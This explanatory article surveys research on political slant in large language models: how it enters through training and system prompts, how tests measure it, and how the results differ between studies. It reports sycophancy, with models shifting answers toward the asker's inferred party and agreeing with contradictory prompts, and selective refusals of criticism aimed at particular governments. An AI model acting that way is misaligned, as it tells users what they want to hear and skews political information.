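# Political opinions in large language models and what they mean for products built on one model

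## How models express political views and how products use them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek run on such models, as do many lesser-known search tools, tutoring programs, news summarisers and voter guides. People ask these products political questions, and the answers depend partly on which company made the model. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 contested issues. Answers from DeepSeek, the only model from a Chinese company, supported the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang and the South China Sea, while answers from the other eight opposed it.

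A model has a political slant if its answers tend to favour one side of a contested political question, whatever the cause. The slant can be to the left, to the right or towards a particular state. Studies from 2023 already placed ChatGPT on the left. Alali and colleagues report that Motoki and co-authors found a very strong correlation (0.957) between ChatGPT's ordinary answers and those it gave while impersonating a Democratic Party supporter. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, a Stanford team compared models with American opinion surveys and found that models refined with human feedback leaned towards the views of more liberal, better educated and richer groups.

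The provider is the company that trains a model and sells or releases it. A builder is a developer or organisation that makes a product using that model, and most builders take no part in training it. A single-model product gets all its text or judgements from one provider's model, and the model's slant can reach users under the builder's name.

### Where a slant can enter

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, so viewpoints common in the collection can become common in the output. In post-training, the provider uses chosen examples and ratings to turn this text predictor (the base model) into an assistant (the chat model), and the people who choose the examples and give the ratings can favour one side, knowingly or not. A provider or builder can also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's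 message to request balance, a conservative voice or silence on a topic. In web retrieval, software searches for pages when the user asks a question and passes them to the model, and the choice of pages can tilt the answer.

There is experimental evidence that pre-training data affects the political views a model expresses. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training collection matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then gave an open model extra pre-training on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese-language political questions were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers. Messing, a co-author, later found that newer commercial models complete phrases from state media substantially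 more often than the models in the original study.

Post-training can also push a model in a chosen political direction, and *It's the humans, not the data*, a 2026 study of geopolitical bias, points to it in its title as the main source of that bias. Providers also use post-training to push models towards balance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for responses that fit written character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The effect of retrieval is less clear because the usual tests leave it out. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), for example, excludes web search because separate systems choose the sources. A model that scores well may therefore still give biased answers in a product that searches the web.

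### What a model's "opinion" is

A model's opinion here means a repeatable pattern in its answers, and the term does not imply that the model believes anything. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) deliberately wrote of opinions "manifested in" models rather than opinions that models have. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) gave a working definition of such an opinion as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on a particular issue. They required at least half of a model's responses to many differently worded requests to share the stance. By that rule, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a clear stance on 180 of 212 issues, and on 69 of those 180 the stance was neutral.

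The repeatability of the pattern varies a good deal. Alali and colleagues tested each of their nine models on their 24 issues, and 118 of the 216 stances survived every change to the prompt, including counter-arguments and translation. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) changed only the contested words in a question, for example using "undocumented migrants" in place of "illegal immigrants". This reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of paired questions for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer it infers the user wants, can make a model's opinions even harder to identify. So a claim about a model's opinion means little without the model's version and the question's wording and format.

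A model can express a political view in several ways. The plainest is to choose "agree" or name the side it finds justified when asked directly. It can also give a one-sided argument. For example, when asked whether the United States should keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because it "shows that human life is always valuable" and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that American readers rated the reply as left-leaning.

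Selective emphasis is harder to catch, since every sentence in the answer may be true. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship in China. The reply left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites, and emphasized the government's lawful management of a "clean space" online.

A model can also express a political view by refusing requests on some topics but not others. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ten commercial models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments that restrict speech, against 14% for governments that permit it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept the request the same and changed only the country. Chinese-developed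 models refused substantially more often when the country was China than when it was a foreign or fictional place. This unevenness is evidence of a political view because a model that declines every political question, though it may be useless to a voter, does not single out one side's questions. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that inaction also takes a side, because it can leave existing problems in place. That is a fair point about consequences, but it makes "neutral" a standard that no answer could meet.

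### How researchers test for slant

One way to measure a model's political views is to give it a questionnaire with a fixed list of statements and add up its replies. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers determine the respondent's position on an economic axis and a social one. The test takes little effort to run and makes models easy to compare. But it was designed mainly for Western politics, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) notes that it covers few current issues. Small changes in the prompt can also change the result. When Röttger and colleagues asked a small Mistral model how it "perceives" the propositions, instead of asking for its "perspective", its position shifted by more than the distance between Joe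 Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart.

Many models don't give usable answers to a questionnaire unless pressed, so researchers often use forced choice, an instruction to pick one of the options and nothing else. In those experiments, run in January 2024, three of the four GPT models gave no usable answer without such an instruction. With it, the two GPT-3.5 versions gave usable answers at least 80% of the time, while the two GPT-4 versions still gave few or none. Some wordings of the instruction included the plea "or I will lose my job". Forced choice can miss neutrality. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and a test that forbids such answers will record a side anyway. Forced choice doesn't always distort the result, though. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) re-ran its forced-choice questions on seven chat models and let them reason in open text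 first. Six models leaned the same way as before, and the seventh was close to neutral under both methods.

Open-ended writing tasks are the closest tests to what products do. *IssueBench* combines 3,916 templates taken from real requests ("write a blog about ...") with 212 issues, each framed neutrally, positively and negatively, for about 2.49 million prompts. It rates each response on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Röttger and colleagues found that when the format changed, GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in free text on roughly one Political Compass proposition in three.

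Labelling is the weak point, because no team can read millions of essays and another model usually does the sorting. The *IssueBench* classifier almost never mistook "pro" for "con", but it often confused "only" with "mostly". In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had people check their judge model, which was right on 31 of 35 direct replies to politicians' posts and 28 of 35 comments written to accompany a quoted post. With such error rates, a gap of a few points between two models may come from the judge's errors. A single label per text also records little about what the text left out.

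The remaining method is to ask people. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) rests on 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics without knowing which model wrote them. Ratings capture what readers notice, which matters to a builder who wants their trust. But readers can miss omissions of facts they don't know, and they can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, concedes in Harrison's account that what users consider neutral may not be correct. On a similar task, Anthropic found that human graders agreed with each other less often (85%) than its own grader model agreed with OpenAI's (92%), though agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right.

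### What the builder controls

In a product built on a single model, the user types a message into the builder's app. The builder's software puts its own system prompt before the message, may attach documents, and sends everything through the provider's API, the interface that outside software uses to reach the model. The app displays the model's text reply under the builder's name and need not tell the user which model wrote it.

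| Layer | Who decides | What can change without the builder acting |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself (pre-training and post-training) | Provider | A newer version can appear behind the same name |
| Filters around the model | Provider | Rules on what the service blocks |
| System prompt | Builder | The wording stays, but a new version may follow it differently |
| Documents and web search | Builder, unless it uses the provider's search tool | The pages a search returns |
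| Name, layout and warnings | Builder | Nothing |

Builders do not inherit the system prompt from a provider's own chat app. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt on its website and apps encourages Claude to discuss topics factually and objectively, and that updates to it do not apply to the API. Builders may set up the model to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic ran its published bias test on Claude with the app's prompt in place, so the results describe the app better than they describe other companies' products built on Claude.

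Builders can partly guard against silent version changes by pinning a dated version of a model. Some model names have no fixed version. OpenAI's "chat-latest", for example, points to whichever fast model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company's *Changelog* records an update to it on 24 June 2026. OpenAI recommends pinning a version and running one's own tests, because the same messages may work differently from one version to the next. However, pinned versions expire. OpenAI's model table of November 2023, which a user copied into the forum post *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), listed one version of GPT-3.5 as expiring about seven months later.

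A builder can run its own copy of an open-weight model instead of using the provider's service. This avoids restrictions applied by the service, but restrictions trained into the model remain in every copy and every product built on it, as Liu and colleagues point out. Their experiments could not separate the two kinds of restriction, but the extra refusals about China also appeared in open-weight models. A builder can also try fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, or steering, which means changing the political answers through instructions alone.

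### One question on two models

Suppose a charity runs an app that explains local ballot measures. (Both replies below are invented.) A resident asks whether the city should cap rents. In the system prompt, the charity asks for a reply in plain language, under 150 words, with no advice on how to vote. The app attaches the text of the measure and the city's cost estimate, then sends everything to the first provider's model.

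The reply opens with tenants who face sudden increases, then has three sentences on families who could stay near their schools, and closes with a clause about economists who expect less new building. It gives no advice on the vote, as instructed. The charity then switches to a second provider and changes nothing else. The new reply opens with developers who might build elsewhere and landlords who might sell, and mentions the sitting tenants last, in half a sentence.

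Both replies contain the same considerations, and neither states a position. A questionnaire might show no difference between the two models, since both could decline to agree or disagree that governments should limit rents. A free-writing test would probably show one as "mostly pro" and the other as "mostly con". The resident sees only one reply, so they can't compare the two.

Because the prompt, the documents and the screen were identical, the difference must come from the providers' side or from chance variation between replies. The charity can check for chance variation by asking the question many times. If the tilt persists, it can rewrite its prompt to require the best two arguments on each side at equal length, and test again. It would have to repeat this process whenever the model version changes. If the app calls the model by a pointer name, the version could change in the week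 before the vote without the charity doing anything.

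## Six models given the same political questions

The rent-cap replies above are fictional, but the Washington Post ran a similar comparison of real models in June 2026. It asked six models the same political questions and counted how often each gave only one side's arguments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7%. Other tests from 2026 ranked the models differently. In one, OpenAI's model was the most neutral of six, and in another, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, leaned right.

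### The Washington Post test

The Post sent its questions through APIs, with no personalisation, and limited each answer to 30 words, according to AInauten News' *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). AInauten News also reports that the Post based the questions on research from Dartmouth and Stanford. This is presumably the study in which Americans rated 24 models on 30 political topics. The Post then classified each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. Because API requests skip the chat apps' own system prompts, the results are closer to what a builder receives than to what a ChatGPT user sees.

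The list appears to have had 30 questions. A critic who later re-ran the test checked 180 of the Post's labels, 30 for each model, and every reported share matches a whole number of answers out of 30. The shares below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and the last column converts them to numbers of answers.

| Model | Company | Only left-leaning arguments | Answers out of 30 |
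|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 70% | 21 |
| Arya | Gab | 50% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 40% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% | 2 |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude in 57%. GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, argued against the death penalty, as DeepSeek did, and gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including an exclusively right-leaning one on transgender rights, but it still gave left-only answers more often. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers.

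With 30 questions, one answer moves a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. Claude and Grok are one answer apart, and Arya is two answers above Claude. If the questions are treated as a sample of those the Post could have asked, the margin of error on Grok's 40% is about 18 points either way, so the order of these three middle models means little. The gap of 22 answers between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to come from the choice of questions.

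### Objections to the test

Critics' first objection was to the 30-word limit, which leaves little room for a second side. Few people ask a chatbot to be that brief. The Post's instructions also asked for ninth-grade language and told the model not to give "the essay" a title, and the word "essay" may have suggested writing that argues for one side. The critic mentioned above removed these instructions in stages and recorded how often two of the models still gave only left-leaning arguments.

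| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| The same without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, and only questions that divide the two parties | 15.8% | 0% |

The objection is largely right about the size of the effect. Instructions with no political content more than doubled GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers, so 80% is not a good estimate of the share of slanted answers in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. But the 30-word limit can't explain the differences between models. Gemini gave both sides in 28 of its 30 answers under the same limit, and GPT-5.5 was more one-sided than Claude in every condition of the re-run. Some real products, such as voice assistants and boxes of text above search results, have similar limits, and it is useful for their builders to know what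 a model leaves out when space is short.

Another objection concerns how the Post coded answers as left or right. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The Post counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans would probably reject it. In the last row of the table, the critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That roughly halved GPT-5.5's remaining share and brought Claude's to zero. The coding also helped Gemini, the only model to offer an argument for conquest, which it suggested could strengthen the American economy. The Post's scheme counted that reply as balance, though it is debatable whether it shows balance or a failure of judgement.

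Some critics say that the evidence on certain questions favours the answer coded as left-leaning. One gives the example of tariffs, citing ample evidence that they tend to do harm, which Republicans also used to cite. The Decoder similarly notes that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. This could explain part of a leftward tendency that all the models share, but not a 73-point gap between two models that had the same evidence available. It also doesn't fit the death penalty or taxes on the wealthy, where people who agree on the facts can still disagree about what matters most. According to Gallup, a majority of Americans have supported the death penalty for decades.

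The Post's rule also errs in the models' favour, because it counts an answer as balanced if it mentions both sides and then recommends the left-wing policy. To catch such answers, the critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the replies to mainstream questions by stricter criteria. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of its replies, but failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration in only 21.1%. Claude showed a preference for the left in 29.5% and always gave right-leaning arguments real consideration. The scoring models come from the same two companies as the models they scored, which is a reason for caution, but GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's labels on 178 of 180 answers. The Post seems to have been right that GPT-5.5 leans left, but to have greatly overstated how often it leaves out the other side.

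### Writing tasks in Swedish

A much larger test produced nearly the opposite result for OpenAI's model. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. The models had to write about 107 political issues, 97 from three online voter guides and ten added by the researchers. The researchers combined each issue with 77 writing tasks from *IssueBench*, such as a policy brief, a speech or a social media caption, all translated into Swedish. Each combination had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all.

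A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text on the *IssueBench* scale from "only pro" to "only con". Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared a sample of 540 texts for two people to check, but the check was unfinished when they released the results. The table shows, for each model, the number of issues on which at least half of its texts on the neutral prompts got the same label. The last column shows how closely the model's positions across all the issues track those of the other five, where 1 is a perfect match.

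| Model | Issues with mostly neutral texts | Issues with mostly "only pro" texts | Average correlation with the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 31 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 |

"Pro" means support for the proposal as worded, whether it comes from the left or the right, and scores run from −2 (only con) to +2 (only pro). No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals when the prompt was neutral. The wording probably contributed to this, because a "neutral" prompt could ask for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the euro", which already invites agreement. The effect appears in the results on gender, where the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing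 the Gender Recognition Act, a change in the opposite political direction.

Grok scored −0.46 and +1.92 on the same two proposals, which put it on the conservative side both times. It also differed from the other models on migration and crime. Grok scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It gave more support than the others to deporting foreigners for minor offences (+1.43 against +0.63) and to banning burqas in public (+1.36 against +0.54).

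Averages like these can hide a lot of variation. Grok's −0.46 on a third legal gender comes from 11 texts wholly in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against. The score excludes three refusals. Two users with different writing tasks could easily have received opposite arguments from the same model. When asked for text against a proposal, every model complied in at least 97% of cases on average.

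Bruinsma and colleagues also measured how far each model was from the eight parties in parliament. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the main centre-right party. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences between parties for any model. "It is not possible to say that the models support any party," Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

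The way distances are calculated further weakens the party comparison. The voter guides code a party's position as 1 or 2 points for or against a proposal, never as zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text on every issue would therefore be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and nearest to the party with the mildest positions. The smallest distances in the study, 1.45 to 1.52, are about what one would expect from such a model. The direct comparison between Grok and the other models on particular issues is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the guides coded the parties.

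### News questions with web search

Grok leaned right more clearly in a test of news questions, which Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on 20 May. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the testers sent 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts from both parties defined a good answer. Forum AI then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

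Almost a quarter of the answers failed the neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times. Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. On election questions, all of Claude's directional failures leaned left, as did 92% of ChatGPT's and 90% of Gemini's, while 76% of Grok's leaned right.

One pair of prompts asserted first that voter ID laws protect democracy and then that they threaten it. Grok took the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT agreed with both statements, which is sycophancy more than a fixed political lean. A test with only one of the prompts would have recorded ChatGPT's agreement as a firm opinion. Claude and Gemini engaged with both statements without endorsing either.

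A chatbot with 16 left-leaning failures and one right-leaning failure in a thousand answers has the same ratio as one with 160 and ten, but the second is ten times as likely to give a user a slanted answer. The ratios also don't measure accuracy. ChatGPT had the most lopsided neutrality failures but by far the smallest share of answers with a factual error, at about 9%, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

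The chatbots in this test cited web pages, so the choice of sources could affect the answers too. About 15% of answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. Claude cited the Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. Such a source may not harm a simple factual answer, but it matters more on a topic such as the treatment of the Uighurs, for which ChatGPT also cited the Global Times.

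### Why the same models rank differently

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different versions. The Post tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, while Bruinsma and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For OpenAI, Bruinsma and colleagues used a pointer name, which may have referred to a different model from the GPT-5.5 that the Post tested. But both tests included Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the disagreement about those two must come mostly from how the tests were designed.

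For GPT, the most likely cause is the length allowed for answers and the kind of task. The Swedish test allowed each model up to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models produce), which is several hundred words, and many of its tasks, such as reports and analyses, call for more than one side. In the re-run of the Post's test, GPT-5.5 became much less one-sided when it could write longer answers. Forum AI's result is compatible with this because its ratio covers only failed answers. A chatbot can be balanced in most of its answers and still lean left in nearly all of those where it fails.

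Grok's results depend heavily on the mix of topics. Its conservative answers cluster around gender, migration and crime, and the Swedish list had 13 issues on migration and 11 on crime. A list with more questions about taxes or health care could place it further left. Grok was the most right-leaning model on the issues where the models in the Swedish test differed most, it gave the most right-leaning answers in the Post's test, and it was the only model whose failures leaned right in Forum AI's test. All three tests place Grok to the right of most of its competitors, but their results differ on whether it is right of center, and the center itself differs between Swedish and American politics. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American test all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

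What a study counts can change the result even more than which questions it asks. The Post counted missing arguments, Bruinsma's team counted the stance of a whole text, and Forum AI counted departures from an expert standard. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias, but its base is all responses, including those to requests for recipes and computer code. A builder choosing a model for a voter guide would learn more from a small test with the guide's own questions, length limit and language than from any of these rankings.

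### What American readers perceive

The Post based its questions on research that used human readers as judges. Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats in seven companies' models. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's. The slant they saw in OpenAI's models was about four times as strong as in Google's. They could not reliably tell Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral ones.

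Andrew Hall and his co-authors repeated the exercise with models available by late summer 2025, and Hall describes the results in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. This time readers rated Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model they did not place noticeably to the left. Grok's position was the reverse in the 2026 tests, but those used later versions of the model, so the two findings need not conflict.

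Party loyalty affected the ratings less than one might expect. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five major models. Supporters of each party rated answers that leaned their way somewhat higher than their opponents did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher ratings to answers without a perceived slant. That is encouraging for builders who fear that neutral answers will bore people, although rating a text in a survey is different from choosing an app to use every day. A short instruction to be neutral also reduced the perceived slant.

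The ratings support the Post's finding that OpenAI's models lean left and Google's are close to balanced. They don't support its result for DeepSeek, which gave 70% left-only answers in 2026 but looked neutral to readers a year earlier. The two studies used different versions of DeepSeek and different methods. Free Systems adds that models asked to grade political bias often disagree with human readers. This is a reason for caution about the Swedish and Forum AI results, which both depend on AI judges.

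### Votes in three parliaments

Thirty questions, or even 107, are a small and selective sample of politics. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having models vote on 2,701 real motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They showed each model only the part of a motion that proposes action, to keep out persuasive language, and told it to answer "for" or "against". Models could also abstain on the Spanish motions. The researchers then compared the answers with the parties' recorded votes.

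In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. Rewording the prompt did not change this order, though smaller models occasionally changed individual votes. The models were mostly small or old, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 2, so the results describe a past generation. Agreement rates can also mislead, because a model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with the parties that vote for the most motions, regardless of what the motions say.

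Chen and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment by keeping each motion the same and comparing each model's votes with and without a party named as its author. Naming a conservative or far-right party tended to reduce support, and the effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Naming a left-wing party had a weaker and less regular effect. For a product that summarises bills or sorts petitions, this is more worrying than a general lean to the left, because the product can treat the same proposal differently depending on who made it.

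### Disagreements that a left/right score misses

Chen's team also placed models and parties on a two-axis map. Political scientists had already rated most of the parties on economics, from left to right, and on culture, from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The team worked out how the parties' votes predict these ratings and applied the same formula to the models' votes. In the Netherlands the models landed near the progressive parties on economics. On culture they scored about 5 to 6, near moderate or mildly traditional parties, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. The formula may exaggerate the moderation, because a model whose votes resemble no party's tends to end up near the middle. Still, looking only at economics would miss the cultural difference between the models and the progressive parties.

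In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also conclude that single-axis tests are insufficient. They found that closed models were markedly more progressive on culture than open-weight ones. In comments on the Post's test, Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, argues that AI companies' decisions can introduce biases that go beyond partisan politics (Hindi, 2026, *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*).

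Attitudes to authoritarian rule are one such case, since people who agree about taxes can still disagree about whether a leader should face free elections. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on this in English and Mandarin. It first used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire with 30 statements such as "an insult to our honor should always be punished". Scores run from 1 to 6, and higher scores mean more authoritarian attitudes. In English, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.89 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.03, while Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged roughly 2.7 to 2.9. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, and Llama reached 3.86, above the midpoint of 3.5.

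The team then asked the models 39 survey questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether they approve of the leader's handling of the economy. The team converted the answers into scores from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and averaged them separately for democratic and authoritarian leaders.

Models with similar left/right scores can still differ in other political opinions, as the results for Google and DeepSeek show. American readers in 2025 rated both companies' models as close to neutral between left and right. In English, both companies' models also rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones by similar margins. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave democratic leaders −0.01 and authoritarian ones −0.15, while DeepSeek V3 rated both groups higher, at +0.20 and +0.02. In Mandarin, Gemini's gap stayed about the same, with scores of +0.21 and +0.05, but DeepSeek's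 shrank to about a quarter of its English size, with scores of +0.20 and +0.15. The readers rated each company's models as a group, and the versions may not match exactly. Even so, a builder who compared the two companies on the American ratings alone would have had no reason to expect this difference in a product for Mandarin speakers.

A less political question produced a similar shift between languages. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked each model to name role models for 222 nationalities. Between 30% and 50% of the people named were political figures, and on average 36% of these were authoritarian in the English answers and 42% in the Mandarin answers. Claude's list included Fidel Castro and Gemini's included Bashar al-Assad. The models may have taken "role model" to mean a famous national figure. When the researchers explicitly defined the term in its moral sense, the three models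 they retested named fewer authoritarian figures but still named some.

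## An experiment that changed only who was asking

The same model can express different political views in English and in Mandarin, or within one language if the user mentions their party. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models the same political questions and changed only a sentence that told the model who was asking. Without the sentence, all six leaned left. When the asker was described as a conservative Republican, all six gave answers closer to those of Republicans on most of the questions that divide the parties.

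### The questions and the introductions

Törnberg and Schimmel, from the University of Amsterdam, used three sets of questions: the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,556 questions from Pew surveys of 2017 to 2021. The surveys are the most useful because Pew recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered, so the models' answers can be compared with those of real people. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 through an API in April 2026, with no system prompt.

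In the first round, each model answered all 1,643 questions with nothing added, as in most earlier studies. For the second round, the researchers kept 587 questions, including the 500 survey questions on which the parties differ most, and asked each in six ways. One version had no introduction. Two began with "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "conservative Republican". The other three introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, a researcher at the Center for American Progress (a progressive think tank) or a researcher at the Heritage Foundation (a conservative one). The questions and answer options were the same in all six versions. The two rounds together produced 30,990 responses.

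Törnberg and Schimmel used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move to match another, to decide which party an answer is closer to. In the example below, a survey asks how much the government should do about some problem. The percentages are invented, and the last two columns give the model's distance from each party if it picks the answer in that row.

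| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Some | 30% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Not much | 15% | 30% | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Nothing | 5% | 40% | 0.75 | 0.33 |

If the model picks "some", the 50% of Democrats who said "a great deal" and the 15% who said "not much" are each one step away, and the 5% who said "nothing" are two steps away. The average is 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.75 steps. The longest possible move is three steps, so dividing by three gives a distance of 0.25. For Republicans, the average is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.20 steps, which gives a distance of 0.40, so the model is closer to Democrats on this question.

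### A large shift to the right and a small one to the left

With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all the survey questions, and the share was higher on questions where the parties disagreed more. All six also scored left of centre on the Political Compass Test and the Pew quiz. The table gives the range across the six models for the 500 most partisan survey questions.

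| Who was asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the same model's share with no introduction |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative introduction had its largest effect on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which stayed closer to Democrats on only 14–15% of the questions. On the Political Compass Test, which the researchers scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from about −1.07 to +0.47. GPT-4o was the only model that remained left of centre on that test, at −0.50. Chance variation can't explain shifts of this size, because the models usually picked the same answer each time when Törnberg and Schimmel asked the 500 questions three more times.

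The progressive introduction brought the models only 0.010 closer to Democrats on average, while the conservative one brought them 0.081 closer to Republicans, about eight times as far. The two think-tank introductions had the same uneven effect on a smaller scale.

### Do the models assume that a liberal is asking?

Törnberg and Schimmel's explanation is that the models treat a question with no introduction as coming from a researcher who wants a left-leaning answer, and adapt to that person. On this account, standard tests of political slant partly measure sycophancy. The progressive introduction changes little because the models were already answering as if to roughly that kind of asker.

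To check this, the researchers took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". With no introduction, the models named the answer most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. The Democratic share was 87% after the progressive introduction and 19% after the conservative one. The researchers also had the models describe the person most likely to be asking. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and most gave the multiple-choice format as the clue.

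These replies fit the explanation, but they also have a simpler one. A model that leans left for some other reason may give its own preferred answer when it has to guess what a stranger wants to hear, especially since the prompt asked for the guess and the model's own answer in the same reply. The models also placed the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle, which is hard to reconcile with answers designed to please a liberal.

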